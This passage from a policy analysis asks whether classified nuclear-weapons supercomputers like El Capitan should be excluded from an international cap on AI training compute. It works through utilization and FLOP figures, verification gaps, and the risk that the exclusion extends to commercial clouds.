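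Supporters of exclusion could add that these machines are few, well known and busy, but a busy machine can still have time for large training runs. Hoang puts the utilization of NNSA's systems at 95% or higher. At 95%, El Capitan would have 18 days a year free, enough for 28 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, and the government could also order training to displace other work.

The main argument against excluding these supercomputers is how much computation they can do. In a year, El Capitan could perform 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% of peak, which is 570 times MIRI's prohibition limit and slightly more than the estimated training compute for Grok 4. Exclusion would add 404 million unexplained GPU-hours to the national total, so even careful accounting at every university could not rule out a prohibited run. Other governments, including the nuclear-armed states outside the NPT, would also expect the right to exclude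 their own machines.

An exclusion for classified work would also be hard to confine to the laboratories. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud service for secret nuclear weapons data, set up with Amazon Web Services. Unless an agreement listed each excluded machine, a government could extend the exclusion to commercial data centers by moving classified work there.

If the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP, excluding El Capitan would be much less dangerous, because a prohibited run would take the entire machine 21 months. The exclusion would need a new review before Mission opened, and inspectors would first have to learn how many chips Mission has.
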